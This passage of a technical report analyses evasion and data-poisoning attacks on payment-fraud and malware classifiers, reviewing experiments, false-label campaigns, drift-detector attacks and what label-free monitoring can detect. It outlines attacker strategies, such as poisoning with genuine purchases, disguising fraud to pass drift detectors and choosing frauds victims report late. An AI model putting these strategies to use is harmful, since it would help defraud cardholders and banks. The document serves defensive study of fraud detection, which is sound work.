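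The table gives the results for an attacker who knew nothing about the bank's system, which was retrained every two weeks. The ranges cover the three strategies. The last column shows the same attacks after the bank adopted a countermeasure, explained below. A support vector machine is a classifier that fits the boundary that best separates the two classes.

| Detector | Stolen | Victims eventually protected | Stolen with the countermeasure |
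|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €42,000–65,000 | 87–91% | €0–7,000 |
| Active learning | €47,000–63,000 | 83–88% | €32,000–61,000 |
| XGBoost | €147,000–265,000 | 71–72% | €0–3,000 |
| Support vector machine | €187,000–350,000 | 57–67% | €21,000–31,000 |
| Neural network | €218,000–309,000 | 54–62% | €39,000–152,000 |
| Logistic regression | €231,000–300,000 | 58–70% | €29,000–124,000 |

Knowing how the bank calculated its features and when it retrained did not consistently help the attacker, except against the random forest. With or without this knowledge, the attacker stole about €42,000 to €388,000 on average, and the bank eventually protected 53% to 91% of the victims. An attacker with a perfect copy of the detector was never caught and stole up to €1.03 million.

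Paladini and colleagues report that poisoned transfers made up 0.011% to 0.024% of the data when the attacker had limited knowledge, and at most 0.043% with full knowledge (converted from the paper's units of a ten-thousandth of a percent). With limited knowledge, that is about 55 to 114 of 476,000 transfers. This is a tiny share of the data, but because fraud is rare, it equals 1% to 2% of the number of frauds in the data set, which is roughly 4,800.

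### How much of the loss was poisoning?

The sums stolen grew by 21% to 128% a week in the limited-knowledge settings. The attacker was designed to try for larger amounts each time, so this growth does not by itself show that the detector was getting weaker.

A third possible cause is a change in the customer's features, which requires no retraining. Several of the detectors compared each transfer with the customer's recent ones. A fraudulent transfer that went undetected became part of that history and raised the customer's apparent spending, so a larger one the next week looked less unusual.

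The researchers didn't run the same attack against a detector that never retrained, so they can't separate these causes, and the euro figures measure evasion and poisoning together. Their comparison of retraining intervals helps only a little. Weekly and two-weekly retraining gave much the same results, except that an attacker with full knowledge of the neural network stole €729,000 to €914,000 under weekly retraining, almost double the two-weekly figure. Both schedules add poisoned data to the training set quickly, so their similar results don't show that poisoning was unimportant.

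Biarese (2023) points out in *AdvBench*, a thesis from the same university, that if a bank periodically retrains its detector, a successful evasion attack is also a poisoning attack. Biarese tried other ways of generating the frauds, again with retraining every two weeks. Unless they knew everything about the detector, attackers stole far less with methods that follow the substitute model's gradient, which are common in attacks on images, than with methods that use only the substitute's output. Biarese attributes this to less accurate substitutes.

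The most important assumption in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* is that customers never report a fraud the detector missed, so r(t) in the notation above is always 0. The simulation protects a customer only if the detector flags a fraud. The researchers defend this by saying that bank staff usually review only flagged transfers, but customers read their statements too. The fraudulent transfers that passed averaged very roughly €500 to €3,900 in the limited-knowledge settings, which many people would notice. If these customers reported fraud as quickly as the invented issuer's customers do, the bank would learn of 40% of the missed frauds within 30 days. It would then correct the labels and secure the accounts, so the experiment probably overstates both the losses and the amount of lasting poison.

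The detectors also flagged transactions unusually readily. On ordinary test data, only 12% to 21% of their alarms were for actual fraud, compared with 50% at the invented issuer. A bank that tolerated fewer false alarms would presumably let more of the attacker's transfers through. This would counteract the previous effect, and it's hard to say which would be larger.

The bank also gave recent transfers more weight in training to keep up with changing customers, as many real systems do. A transfer t hours old had weight e^(−t/4380), so an eight-week-old one counted about three quarters as much as a new one. Favouring recent data is sensible when behaviour drifts, but the newest records also have the least reliable labels.

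### Training on artificial frauds

The countermeasure in the table's last column is meant to stop the first fraud from passing the detector. The bank takes genuine transfers at random and keeps their amounts and times, but changes the details that a thief would find hard to copy, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. Each altered transfer resembles a careful fraud against the customer who made the original. The bank runs these artificial frauds through its detector, labels the ones that pass as fraud, and retrains the detector with them in place of the original transfers. It repeats this at every retraining.

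The countermeasure helped XGBoost most, cutting losses by 98% or more when the attacker had limited knowledge. In several settings, the attacker stole nothing. The random forest did nearly as well. Even when the attacker knew every detail, including the countermeasure, losses fell by 18% to 84%, but the detector still protected almost nobody.

The tradeoff was 13% to 83% more false alarms, depending on the detector. If the invented issuer's 1,500 monthly false alarms grew in the same proportion, its investigators would get about 200 to 1,240 more each month. They can handle only 3,000 alerts, so the extra false alarms would displace other alerts, some of them real fraud.

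The countermeasure generally helped, but its benefit for active learning was small. In one setting, the attacker stole 32% more with the countermeasure than without it. (The paper's introduction lists this figure as a reduction, but its results table shows an increase.) With weekly retraining, the worst increase was 39%. Each figure comes from three runs with randomly chosen victims, so the increases may be partly due to chance.

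The method was also better at stopping a first fraud than later ones. Once one fraudulent transfer had passed, the attacker could often continue, and in a few settings theft grew faster from week to week than before, though from a much smaller base. Paladini and colleagues conclude that later frauds may need a different defence. Removing unusual records before training, a common remedy for poisoning, did not consistently help, because these frauds imitate the victim's normal transfers.

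The countermeasure also assumes that the training data is clean when the attack begins. A bank can have experts inspect and clean its old data, but its most recent months always contain frauds that nobody has reported yet.

### False reports

Other attackers supply the wrong label themselves through a feedback channel meant for honest customers. The best-documented cases come from email, where users can mark a message as "not spam" and the filter learns from their reports.

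In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's defences against abuse, Bursztein (2018) reports that advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein gives no evidence that these attempts changed the filter, so the case shows that attackers try to poison deployed classifiers but not how often they succeed.

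In an earlier study, *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where spammers used hijacked accounts to vote their own messages "not spam". Their detection method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts. They report that the votes caused the provider to mislabel spam as legitimate, which let the spammers' addresses keep sending for longer. This is stronger evidence than an attempt to change labels, but the study did not measure a retrained model's errors.

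In payments, the closest equivalent of a "not spam" vote is a customer's confirmation that a suspicious payment was genuine. A thief who has taken over the victim's phone number or email account may answer instead. The resulting false "legitimate" label could be more harmful than one the operator merely assumed, because the operator has a record of someone checking it.

Dishonest disputes have the opposite effect, because they get legitimate purchases labeled as fraud. A cardholder buys something, receives it, and then tells the bank the payment was fraudulent to get the money back. The payments industry calls this first-party or "friendly" fraud. It's hard to measure because a successful false claim leaves much the same record as an honest one.

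Dishonest disputes can make a classifier's recall look too low. Suppose 100 of the invented issuer's genuine payments each month end in a dishonest dispute, and the classifier had flagged none of them. After 120 days, the records contain 1,975 true frauds and 100 false ones. Recall according to the records is then 72%, below the true 75%. Unreported fraud makes recall look too high, so an operator with both problems could see a roughly correct figure because the two errors happened to cancel.

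The next model also learns from these 100 payments. The cardholder really made them, so they come from the cardholder's own device and use the usual address. If there are enough payments like these, the model will treat ordinary behaviour as risky and raise more false alarms.

Most people who file false disputes presumably want a refund and don't care what the classifier learns, so under the definition used here their disputes are usually bad data rather than poisoning. An organised group could file false disputes to overload investigators or damage a merchant. Bursztein describes similar abuse in other settings, such as the 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push CNN's app down the rankings. The scale of false disputes should be more limited because each one requires a purchase and a card in somebody's name, at least while stolen identities cost more than the email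 accounts needed to leave ratings.

An operator can also import false labels from other companies, as has happened in the antivirus industry. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, recounts an experiment that the antivirus firm Kaspersky publicised in 2010. A German computer magazine created ten harmless files, and VirusTotal, a service that shares antivirus verdicts, received false reports that Kaspersky's product had detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared the files dangerous. Some may have copied the verdict, so this doesn't prove that a trained model changed, but customers would have seen the same false alarm either way.

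Hostile cases followed. Kaspersky Lab (2015) stated that in 2012 an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused false detections at several firms, including its own. Reuters reported that Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined printer code in March 2013, but also noted that false alarms have many causes. (Anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had itself sabotaged rivals in this way, which the company denied.)

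Recent work suggests that models trained on labels supplied by others are easy to mislead. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered files so that antivirus products labelled them wrongly, then trained eight malware detectors on those labels. On average, the detectors misclassified 92% of the targeted files, although the poison for each target made up only 0.06% of the training data. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bank that trains on fraud labels from a shared industry database also depends on other people's judgement, but this attack was specific to software files.

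### Poison with the right label

An attacker can also poison a model with correctly labeled records, as in the clean-label attacks described earlier. In payments, the attacker could use their own card to make real purchases that share an unusual combination of features, until the model learns to score that combination as low-risk, and then commit fraud with the same combination. Because the earlier purchases are real, no cardholder has a reason to dispute them, so waiting longer for their labels doesn't expose the poisoning.

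The most relevant recent experiment concerns malware. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) models an operator that retrains its classifier to keep up with new software. A second model, the drift detector, picks out the files least like the training data. Analysts inspect these files and add them to the next training set with correct labels. The attacker plants a backdoor by making the same small alteration to many harmless files, hoping that malware with this alteration will later be classified as harmless.

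The researchers used the same alterations for evasion and for poisoning, so their results show how much poisoning adds to evasion alone, which the bank experiment does not. With the smallest alterations to Windows programs, 78% to 79% of the malware evaded a classifier that had not been poisoned. After the operator retrained the classifier with 1,000 poisoned files, 74% to 86% evaded it, depending on how the attacker had designed the alteration. For Android apps, the share rose from 71–72% to 87–88% with 4,000 poisoned files. Poisoning thus added about 15 percentage points for the Android apps and at most 8 for the Windows programs, where it sometimes made the attack weaker. With the largest alterations to Windows programs, at least 95% of the malware evaded the classifier without poisoning, so poisoning could add little.

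Adding more poison could make the attack less effective. To succeed, the malware had to get past both the classifier and the drift detector, which selected files for analysts to review. Some of these detectors learn a compact map of the data, with harmless files clustered around a centre. When the training set contained many similar poisoned files, the detector had to spread them out to tell them apart. There was little room near the centre, so malware with the backdoor landed further away and looked more suspicious.

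This test was severe in that every new file added to the training set came from the attacker. It also shows a weakness in choosing training examples by how unusual they are, because an attacker can make unusual files on purpose. Fraud investigators face a milder version of the problem, since the model's scores determine which payments they label first. The percentages don't carry over to card payments, though, because software is easy to alter and upload in bulk, while each poisoned payment needs an account and some money.

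### Tampering with the records

An insider or intruder who can write to the training data can poison it immediately. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, cites an experiment in which flipping 5% of the labels in a set of insurance claims cut fraud recall from 88% to 47%.

The figure comes from a much cruder attack than the one on the Italian bank, with a poisoned share over 100 times as large. Such an attack would also be easy to notice where fraud is rare. If someone flipped 5% of the invented issuer's labels at random, about 49,900 genuine payments a month would be labelled as fraud, alongside some 1,900 real frauds, and the recorded fraud rate would jump from 0.2% to more than 5%. A careful insider would change only the labels that helped the attack, such as those of frauds using one particular disguise. The altered records would then look like missed frauds that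 had not yet been reported, though a later report might not correct them if the insider could change the labels back.

### Models that retrain continually

An operator that frequently retrains its model gives an attacker more opportunities to influence it, and may also let the attacker influence when retraining happens. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes attackers who inject false data to imitate drift. A system that retrains whenever it detects drift would adapt to a change that never happened. False data could also slow its adaptation to a real change. Korycki and Krawczyk found that the drift detectors of the time could not distinguish real drift from imitated drift, and they designed a detector meant to resist such attacks.

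There is still little research on this kind of attack. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) describes poisoning as largely unexplored in continual learning, where a model learns from successive batches of data. It also finds most standard defences unsuitable, because they assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. Poisoned data that makes up a small fraction of a bank's whole history can still be a large fraction of its latest batch, especially in a small segment such as payments to new recipients. In fraud detection, Lunghi and colleagues present *FRAUD-RLA*, an attack that learns from whether each payment is accepted or refused, but they leave the delays caused by human reviewers to future work.

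Late labels are harder to correct for models that learn from each batch once and then discard it. The bank in the 2023 experiment kept its old transfers, so a late report could in principle have corrected the label before the next training run. When a model has discarded the batch, correcting the label in the bank's database has no effect on the model. The operator has to train it on the transaction again, now labelled as fraud, and even that may not fully undo the effect of the original label.

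## What can monitoring see before the labels arrive?

Until customers report the frauds a classifier missed, the operator has to judge the classifier from the payments, the scores, and what investigators found when they checked the alerts.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Most monitoring tools use only the payments and the scores, and a short argument limits what any such tool can detect.

The deployed model f gives a payment with features X the score f(X), and the same features always get the same score until somebody replaces the model. A label-free monitor calculates a statistic T from a batch of payments and their scores, and raises an alarm if T is too high. Because the features determine the scores, T depends only on the features.

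If P(Y|X) changes but P(X) stays the same, a statistic T computed only from unlabeled data keeps the same distribution, so the monitor raises an alarm as often as before. If it gives a false alarm in 5% of normal months, it will also raise an alarm in only 5% of the months when the model is failing because of such a change. Using a more elaborate statistic, combining several statistics or collecting more unlabeled data doesn't help.

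The question of when a change is detectable before the labels arrive goes back at least to *Change with Delayed Labeling* (Žliobaitė, 2010). Krempl and Spiliopoulou (2013) summarise the answer in their tutorial *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams*: unlabelled data can reveal a change in P(Y|X) if P(X) changes with it. Otherwise the monitor misses the change. It can also give a false alarm when the inputs change but the risk does not.

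Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express (2025) state the same limit in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*. Even when the inputs and P(Y|X) both change, the monitor reacts to the inputs, and it would have raised the same alarm if P(Y|X) had stayed the same.

The argument depends on two conditions, one of which is that P(X) stays exactly the same. A new disguise normally shifts P(X) by up to the fraud rate, so real evasion attacks come close to meeting this condition but usually don't meet it exactly.

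The other condition is that f stays the same, but poisoning changes f at the next retraining. The scores can then shift even if customers and fraudsters behave as before. An operator can measure this shift precisely by scoring the same day's payments with the old model and the new one. But a model that has correctly learned about a new kind of fraud will also produce different scores, so the operator can't tell from the comparison which model is right.

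### Solozobov's test on online payments

Solozobov tested the limit on IEEE-CIS, the set of online payments that *FraudBench* also used. It contains 590,540 transactions over 182 days, of which 3.5% are fraud. The test measures how good the evidence about a model is, using an "evidence sufficiency" score:

S(t) = A(t) × [0.20 C(t) + 0.30 F(t) + 0.30 R(t) + 0.20 P(t)]

Every part of the formula runs from 0 to 1:

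- **Completeness, C,** is the share of recent decisions that have confirmed labels.
- **Freshness, F,** is e^(−0.02δ), where δ is the age in days of the latest confirmed labels. After 30 days it is about 0.55.
- **Reliability, R,** is how well the model performs. With labels, Solozobov uses the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low.
- **Representativeness, P,** is how closely the current inputs match those of a reference period. (It is a score, not a probability.)
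- **The gate, A,** is min(1, C/0.6) × min(1, R/τ), where τ is the lowest acceptable reliability. It pulls down the whole score if completeness or reliability is too low, so that good marks elsewhere can't hide the problem.

Solozobov treats a score of at least 0.8 as sufficient evidence and a score below 0.5 as insufficient.

The study calculates S(t) in two ways. The actual score uses the true labels. The proxy score estimates R and P with label-free monitors, which track the PSI of the model's scores, the PSI of 52 features, and how uncertain the model's predictions are. C and F, which make up half of the weight in the formula, are the same in both versions.

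Solozobov trained a logistic regression model on the first 30 days and monitored it over five further windows of 30 days each. The model was deliberately weak, with an F1 of 0.133 in the first window. Solozobov then made three altered versions of the data. The first added random noise to three features, including the amount. The second added noise and changed some labels. The third, meant to simulate evasion, left the features unchanged and relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate was 0.2%. A window counted as detected if its proxy score was more than 0.05 below the score for the same window in the unaltered data.

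| Change to the data | Windows detected | Proxy score, last window | Actual score, last window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.294 | 0.167 |
| Noise in three features | 5 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.121 |
| Noise and changed labels | 5 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate | 0 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

The relabelling lowered the actual score by 0.159, but the proxy score was already 0.127 too high in the unaltered data. Solozobov calls the whole gap between the proxy score of 0.294 and the actual score of 0.008 "the irreducible governance risk", which overstates the effect of the relabelling.

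The proxy score, S(t), also falls steeply when nothing is wrong with the model. In the unaltered data it fell from 0.751 in the first window to 0.294 in the last, mainly because the labels became older and scarcer. Solozobov regards its drop below 0.5 in the fourth window as correct, since the evidence had become insufficient by then. But a risk committee already knows that the labels are late, so it learns little from the fall.

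A companion paper by Solozobov, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, repeats the test on 1,370,742 loans that the online lender Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. It trains a model on the 2008 loans and uses four monitors to compare each later year with 2008. Changing 3% to 25% of the default labels, and nothing else, did not change any monitor's reading in any of the ten years.

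The loan study also compared two versions of the data with identical noise in the features, and changed the labels in only one. The monitors' readings were again identical. The second "5 of 5" in the table is therefore due to the noise, not the changed labels.

False alarms were a serious problem with the loans. Borrowers and lending standards changed so much over the decade that all four monitors exceeded their thresholds in every year from 2012, even without added noise. The paper acknowledges that a real lender would have replaced a model from 2008 well before 2018. Adding noise changed the combined alarm level only in 2011. It did raise the PSI values, by up to 1.84 for the features, but calculating that rise requires a copy of the same year's loans without the noise, which no lender has.

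The paper also cites a study of supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

### What the relabelling test leaves out

Relabelling is a poor imitation of evasion, because Solozobov changed only the labels, whereas an evading fraudster changes the payment itself and it is still fraud. The monitors never use labels, so the result had to be zero. The loan study acknowledges this, calling its own zero a "structural verification". Relabelling is a reasonable way to check that no labels have leaked into the monitors, but it doesn't show whether they can detect disguised fraud.

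The relabelled data also doesn't reproduce the effects of evasion. When fraudsters evade a classifier, their payments get lower scores, so some alerts disappear and recall falls. In the relabelled data every payment keeps its score, so the number of alerts doesn't change. If Solozobov picked the frauds to relabel at random, recall would stay roughly the same too, and F1 would collapse only because almost every alert would now count as a false alarm.

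This is closer to label corruption. An insider who secretly changed fraud labels to "legitimate" would produce data like this, and so would a long delay in customers' reports. But it isn't a full test of poisoning either, because Solozobov never retrained the model on the altered labels.

The successful detections need the same caution. The noise affected payments in general, and it pushed the PSI of the features to about 13 times the level at which the feature monitor's contribution to the score reaches zero. Even if all the fraud in this data set changed bin, the PSI would be only 0.026, according to the earlier calculation. So the study shows that the monitors detect a very large change in the inputs and detect nothing when the inputs don't change. Real evasion falls between these cases, much nearer to no change. A better test would alter only the frauds, and only in the fields that a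 fraudster can set.

### Fewer alerts, for either of two reasons

Real evasion affects the number of alerts, which the operator can count. Suppose the invented issuer from the earlier sections flags every payment that scores above a fixed threshold, which normally produces 3,000 alerts a month, half of them fraud. Fraudsters then find a disguise that gets half of the previously caught frauds past the model. The issuer now catches 750 frauds instead of 1,500 but still has 1,500 false alarms, so alerts fall to 2,250 and precision falls from 50% to 33%.

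A drop of that size should be obvious in a plain count of alerts. If alerts arrived independently, chance would typically move the monthly count by about 55. The PSI, the industry's standard index, would be only about 0.0002 between flagged and unflagged payments, because alerts are such a small share of all payments. The plain count is therefore much more useful here.

The count can't show why the alerts fell. There may be only half as much fraud as before, because the police arrested a gang or the fraudsters moved to another bank.

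| | Normal month | Half the caught frauds now pass | Fraud halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Frauds caught | 1,500 | 750 | 750 |
| False alarms | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Alerts | 3,000 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Precision | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Frauds missed | 500 | 1,250 | 250 |
| Recall | 75% | 37.5% | 75% |

The alerts and the precision are identical in the last two columns, although the issuer misses 1,250 frauds in one case and 250 in the other. The investigators' labels don't reveal the difference, because they cover only the payments that the model flagged.

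The inputs may not distinguish the two worlds either, because both could contain the same million payments with the same features and differ only in whether 1,000 of the approved ones are fraud. The impossibility argument therefore applies here too, even though the monitor has some labels.

The ambiguity matters because the two explanations require opposite responses. A manager who sees fewer alerts, and fewer confirmed frauds among them, could easily conclude that fraud is falling and move investigators to other work.

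An issuer that always investigates its 3,000 highest-scoring payments, roughly as the system of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues does, would have the same number of alerts, but 750 of them would now come from just below the old cut-off. If none of those 750 were fraudulent, precision would be 25% in both cases. But if a fraudster changed each payment only as much as necessary, those payments would also score just below the old cut-off. If 150 of the 750 were disguised frauds, precision would be 30%. Precision can therefore reveal a little about evasion when the workload is fixed, but only if the disguised payments still score high enough to be investigated.

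### Estimating errors without labels

Several methods go beyond detecting change and estimate the model's performance. Without labels, they have to assume something about P(Y|X).

The simplest method relies on calibration. A model is calibrated if its scores match the true frequencies. For example, 30% of the payments with a score of 0.3 are fraud. Adding up a calibrated model's scores gives the expected number of frauds. Solozobov describes one version of this method, confidence-based performance estimation from the company NannyML, as the main open-source approach in the industry.

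If the hypothetical issuer's model is calibrated, its 3,000 alerts have an average score of 0.5, which implies 1,500 frauds. The other 997,000 payments have an average score of about 0.0005, which implies about 500 more. The estimated recall is therefore 1,500 out of 2,000, or 75%, which matches the true recall.

Now suppose fraudsters disguise 750 of the caught frauds so that they get the same scores as ordinary approved payments. Together these add less than one fraud to the estimate. If the remaining 2,250 alerts still have an average score of 0.5, the method estimates 1,125 frauds caught and about 500 missed, a recall of 69%, when the true recall is 37.5%. Investigators would soon find only 750 frauds among the alerts instead of the expected 1,125. The issuer would then know that the calibration had failed, but it would find exactly the same shortfall if fraud had halved.

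Solozobov points out the circularity: the estimate depends on calibration, and calibration fails when P(Y|X) changes. Checking it again takes labels.

#### A second model that predicts errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan train a second model on labelled data to predict the size of the first model's errors from the inputs, without relying on the first model's own confidence. They use more labelled data to choose a cut-off that separates probable large errors from small ones. Once the system is running, they track the share of new cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm if it rises by more than sampling error can explain. The test allows for continual checking, so an operator can look every day without accumulating false alarms.

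The second model predicted the exact error poorly in the experiments, but it only has to rank cases roughly. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts on four data sets, covering house prices, bicycle hire, credit applications and health, and about 11% of its alarms were false. The researchers created these shifts by withholding some kinds of case from the first model's training data and bringing them back later. On census data, where the shifts came from real differences between American states and years, the method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

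None of these tests involved an attacker, and the method's guarantee covers only false alarms. That guarantee holds if the share of cases that the second model wrongly places above the cut-off doesn't rise. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this condition always holds exactly, but they note that a large violation would require a shift aimed at those cases. An attacker could cause such a shift, for instance by sending many odd-looking payments that the fraud model classifies correctly.

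The bigger worry is that the monitor will fail to raise an alarm when errors increase. At the invented issuer, half of the alerts are errors, compared with about one in 2,000 of the approved payments. A second model trained on this record would learn that errors are concentrated among the alerts. When the disguise cuts the alerts from 3,000 to 2,250, the share of payments with a high predicted error would probably fall too. The monitor would then report an improvement, even though the true number of errors, counting both false alarms and missed frauds, had risen from 2,000 to 2,750.

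#### Betting against "nothing has changed"

*WATCH* (2025), by Prinster and colleagues, uses a conformal test martingale, which works like a running bet that something has changed. The stake starts at 1 and grows when new data fit the old pattern badly. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. According to Solozobov's summary, *WATCH* adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for extreme ones or for changes in P(Y|X).

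A monitor can detect a change in P(Y|X) alone only by using data that depend on Y, and for missed fraud no such data exist during the blind period. Even with labels, it can miss some changes. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs changes that leave the monitor's scores unchanged, and *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) warns that an attacker who knows how the monitor calculates its scores could design such changes.

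#### PRODEM, on real card fraud

The most relevant evidence comes from the payments industry. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, by Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard (2025), presents a system called PRODEM. (This is a different Sethi from the co-author of Kantardzic.) Like the J.P. Morgan method, PRODEM uses a second model to predict the fraud model's errors. The second model can be larger and slower than the fraud model, which has to be fast enough for live payments.

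The team tested PRODEM on nine months of data from a large card issuer, with over 3 million transactions a month. They trained the fraud model on the first two months and the error model on the third, then monitored the remaining six. A second data set covered about 5 million accounts at a large issuer. PRODEM raises an alarm if the estimated share of fraud value that the model detects falls below 75% of its starting level, or if estimated false positives rise above 125% of their starting level. A rise in the ratio of false to true positives can also trigger the alarm.

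On both data sets, PRODEM raised its alarm in the fourth month of monitoring, a month before the best of four simpler label-free methods. The table compares PRODEM's estimates for all six months with what the labels eventually showed.

| Data | Measure | Actual change | PRODEM's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Share of fraud value detected | −55.6% | −34.1% |
| Transactions | False positives | +201% | +170% |
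| Accounts | Share of fraud value detected | −32.4% | −51.3% |
| Accounts | False positives | +173% | +144% |

PRODEM's estimates were in the right direction every time. Its false-positive estimates were fairly close, but investigators can supply that figure within days. The share of fraud value detected is more useful and harder to obtain, and PRODEM greatly overestimated it on one data set and greatly underestimated it on the other.

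Another problem is that the printed formula for that estimate needs true labels, which an operator would not have yet. It divides the estimated value of the detected fraud by the total value of all fraud, and calculates that total from the labels. The researchers may have used a substitute in practice, but the paper doesn't describe one. The paper also doesn't compare PRODEM with watching the late labels as they arrive, so PRODEM's one-month gain is over other label-free tools.

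Even so, this deterioration occurred in a real payment network, which makes it better evidence than noise added to a public data set. It shows that at least some fraud model failures leave traces in the inputs. It can't show whether failures caused by evasion do, because Sethi and colleagues don't separate the fraudsters' adaptation from seasonal and other changes in those months. The error model also learned from a single month of mistakes, and an evasion method invented later may cause mistakes of a different kind.

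Poisoning also affects any error model, because an error model is trained on past decisions labeled right or wrong. When a fraud passes and nobody reports it, that decision is labeled correct, so the error model learns the same mistake as the fraud model it is supposed to check.

#### Comparing several models

Operators can also run two or more fraud models side by side and watch how often they disagree. Neither Solozobov nor the loan study tested this method, but Solozobov rates it "moderate" for detecting changes in P(Y|X), higher than the monitors in the experiment, and the loan study calls it the most promising option against adversarial drift.

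Strictly speaking, the rating contradicts the impossibility argument. Both models calculate their scores from the same features, so if P(X) stays the same, their rate of disagreement does too. Disagreement can help detect evasion only because disguising fraudulent payments changes their features. One model may flag a disguise tuned to another, particularly if the attacker hasn't been able to study the first. But disguises can also transfer between models, which helps a fraudster who uses a substitute model and could make both of the operator's models miss the same disguise.

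### Drift detectors under attack

All the monitors so far average over many payments, so a few hundred disguised frauds in a million transactions go unnoticed. A detector can instead judge each input separately and send the most unusual ones to an analyst. Yang and colleagues attacked two such detectors in the malware study from the previous section. In most tests, analysts could inspect the 500 most unusual files.

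The two detectors measure unusualness differently. CADE uses a compact map of the kind already described, with a separate area for malware. For each class it finds the centre and the typical distance of the training files from it. If a new file lies at distance d from the centre and the typical distance is m, its anomaly score for that class is

|d − m| / (b × m)

where b is a constant. CADE ranks files by their lowest score for any class, so a file counts as unusual only if it fits none of them.

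Transcendent draws a boundary between harmless and malicious files and measures how far each file lies from it. It then calculates the share of training files in the predicted class that lie no further from the boundary than the new file. A high share means the new file is typical of that class. Transcendent also checks that the file doesn't fit the other class.

Suppose files are points on a line. The boundary is at 0, the centre of the harmless files is at 10, and most harmless files lie within 2 of that centre. An attacker alters a malicious file so heavily that it lands at 30. CADE rates this file as extremely unusual because it is 20 from the centre, but Transcendent rates it as typical as a harmless file can be, because no harmless training file is further from the boundary.

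In the experiments, larger alterations worked better against the classifier alone, and the largest got nearly all the malware past it. When CADE was also in place, making an already large alteration larger could lower the attacker's overall success, because the altered files had feature values unlike anything in the training data. The attacker's success fell less when the alteration was designed to bring files close to the centre of the harmless files in a substitute map, instead of only to fool a substitute classifier.

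Large alterations designed to fool a classifier worked better against Transcendent than against CADE. Changing a file so that it fell deep within the harmless class got it past both the classifier and the drift detector. Transcendent was even easier to evade when it took its measurements from inside an ordinary classifier, one not trained to keep the two classes far apart.

With CADE on Android apps, the success of some attack designs fell when the attacker altered 100 features instead of 50, chosen from the 200 that mattered most. Success could rise again when the attacker altered 200 features chosen from a list of 1,000. An attacker with more options can find changes that make an input look harmless but not unusual.

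Adding more poisoned files could make the attack less successful against CADE and against the version of Transcendent that used the same kind of map. The measured distances only partly support the previous section's explanation that similar poisoned files crowd the harmless centre. On a small map of Windows programs, with one design of the alteration, increasing the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 raised the disguised malware's average distance from the harmless centre from 1.15 to 2.33. With another design, the average distance fell slightly, from 1.77 to 1.67. On a larger map, which had more room to keep files apart, the distances also fell slightly. Crowding therefore seems to depend on the size of the map and on how the attacker designs the poison, so an operator can't count on it as a defence.

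Such detectors would be harder to use on payments. The analysts' 500 files made up 8% of that month's Windows programs and 12% of the Android apps. The invented issuer investigates 0.3% of its payments, and to reach even 8% it would have to investigate 80,000 a month. Genuine customers also make strange payments when they travel or move house. A fraudster who can change only a few features is also less likely to overdo the disguise, which was the mistake that CADE detected. Still, a detector that flags a particular payment gives the investigator a cardholder to phone, unlike a change in the PSI.

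## How do late labels and training records tell the two attacks apart?

The hypothetical issuer's alerts fell from 3,000 to 2,250 in a month, either because fraud had halved or because half of the frauds it used to catch were now going undetected. Customers' reports of missed fraud can show which happened, and they start to arrive within weeks.

### Counting the early reports

Customers of this issuer report 40% of missed frauds within 30 days of the transaction, which gives 200 reports for a normal month. If fraud has halved, the issuer misses 250 frauds and receives 100 reports. If fraudsters have found a way to disguise their transactions, it misses 1,250 and receives 500. Chance would typically move counts of this size by 10 to 22, so the issuer could hardly confuse the two cases.

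The issuer can also estimate its recall. Dividing 500 reports by 0.4 gives 1,250 missed frauds, and investigators caught another 750, so the estimated recall is 37.5%, which is the true figure. The issuer doesn't need a full month of transactions to tell the cases apart. For a single week's transactions, it would expect about 47 reports after 30 days in normal times, 23 if fraud has halved and 117 under evasion. It could therefore recognise the disguise about 37 days after it first appeared.

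Solozobov seems to mean this kind of calculation by "outcome-maturity modeling", one of seven proposed ways to monitor a model before its labels are complete. The paper tests only three of the seven, not including this one. It also reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model, so early reports could save them months.

The calculation assumes that customers report the new frauds as quickly as the old ones. A fraudster can make this false by choosing frauds that victims notice late, such as small monthly charges that look like a subscription, or payments from accounts that the owner rarely checks. Suppose no victims report these frauds in the first 30 days, 10% report them by day 60 and 60% by day 120, while customers still report the other missed frauds at the usual speed.

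| | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Reported by day 30 | By day 60 | By day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 1,500 | 500 | 200 | 350 | 475 |
| All fraud halves | 750 | 250 | 100 | 175 | 238 |
| Disguise, usual reporting | 750 | 1,250 | 500 | 875 | 1,188 |
| Disguise, late reporting | 750 | 1,250 | 200 | 425 | 925 |
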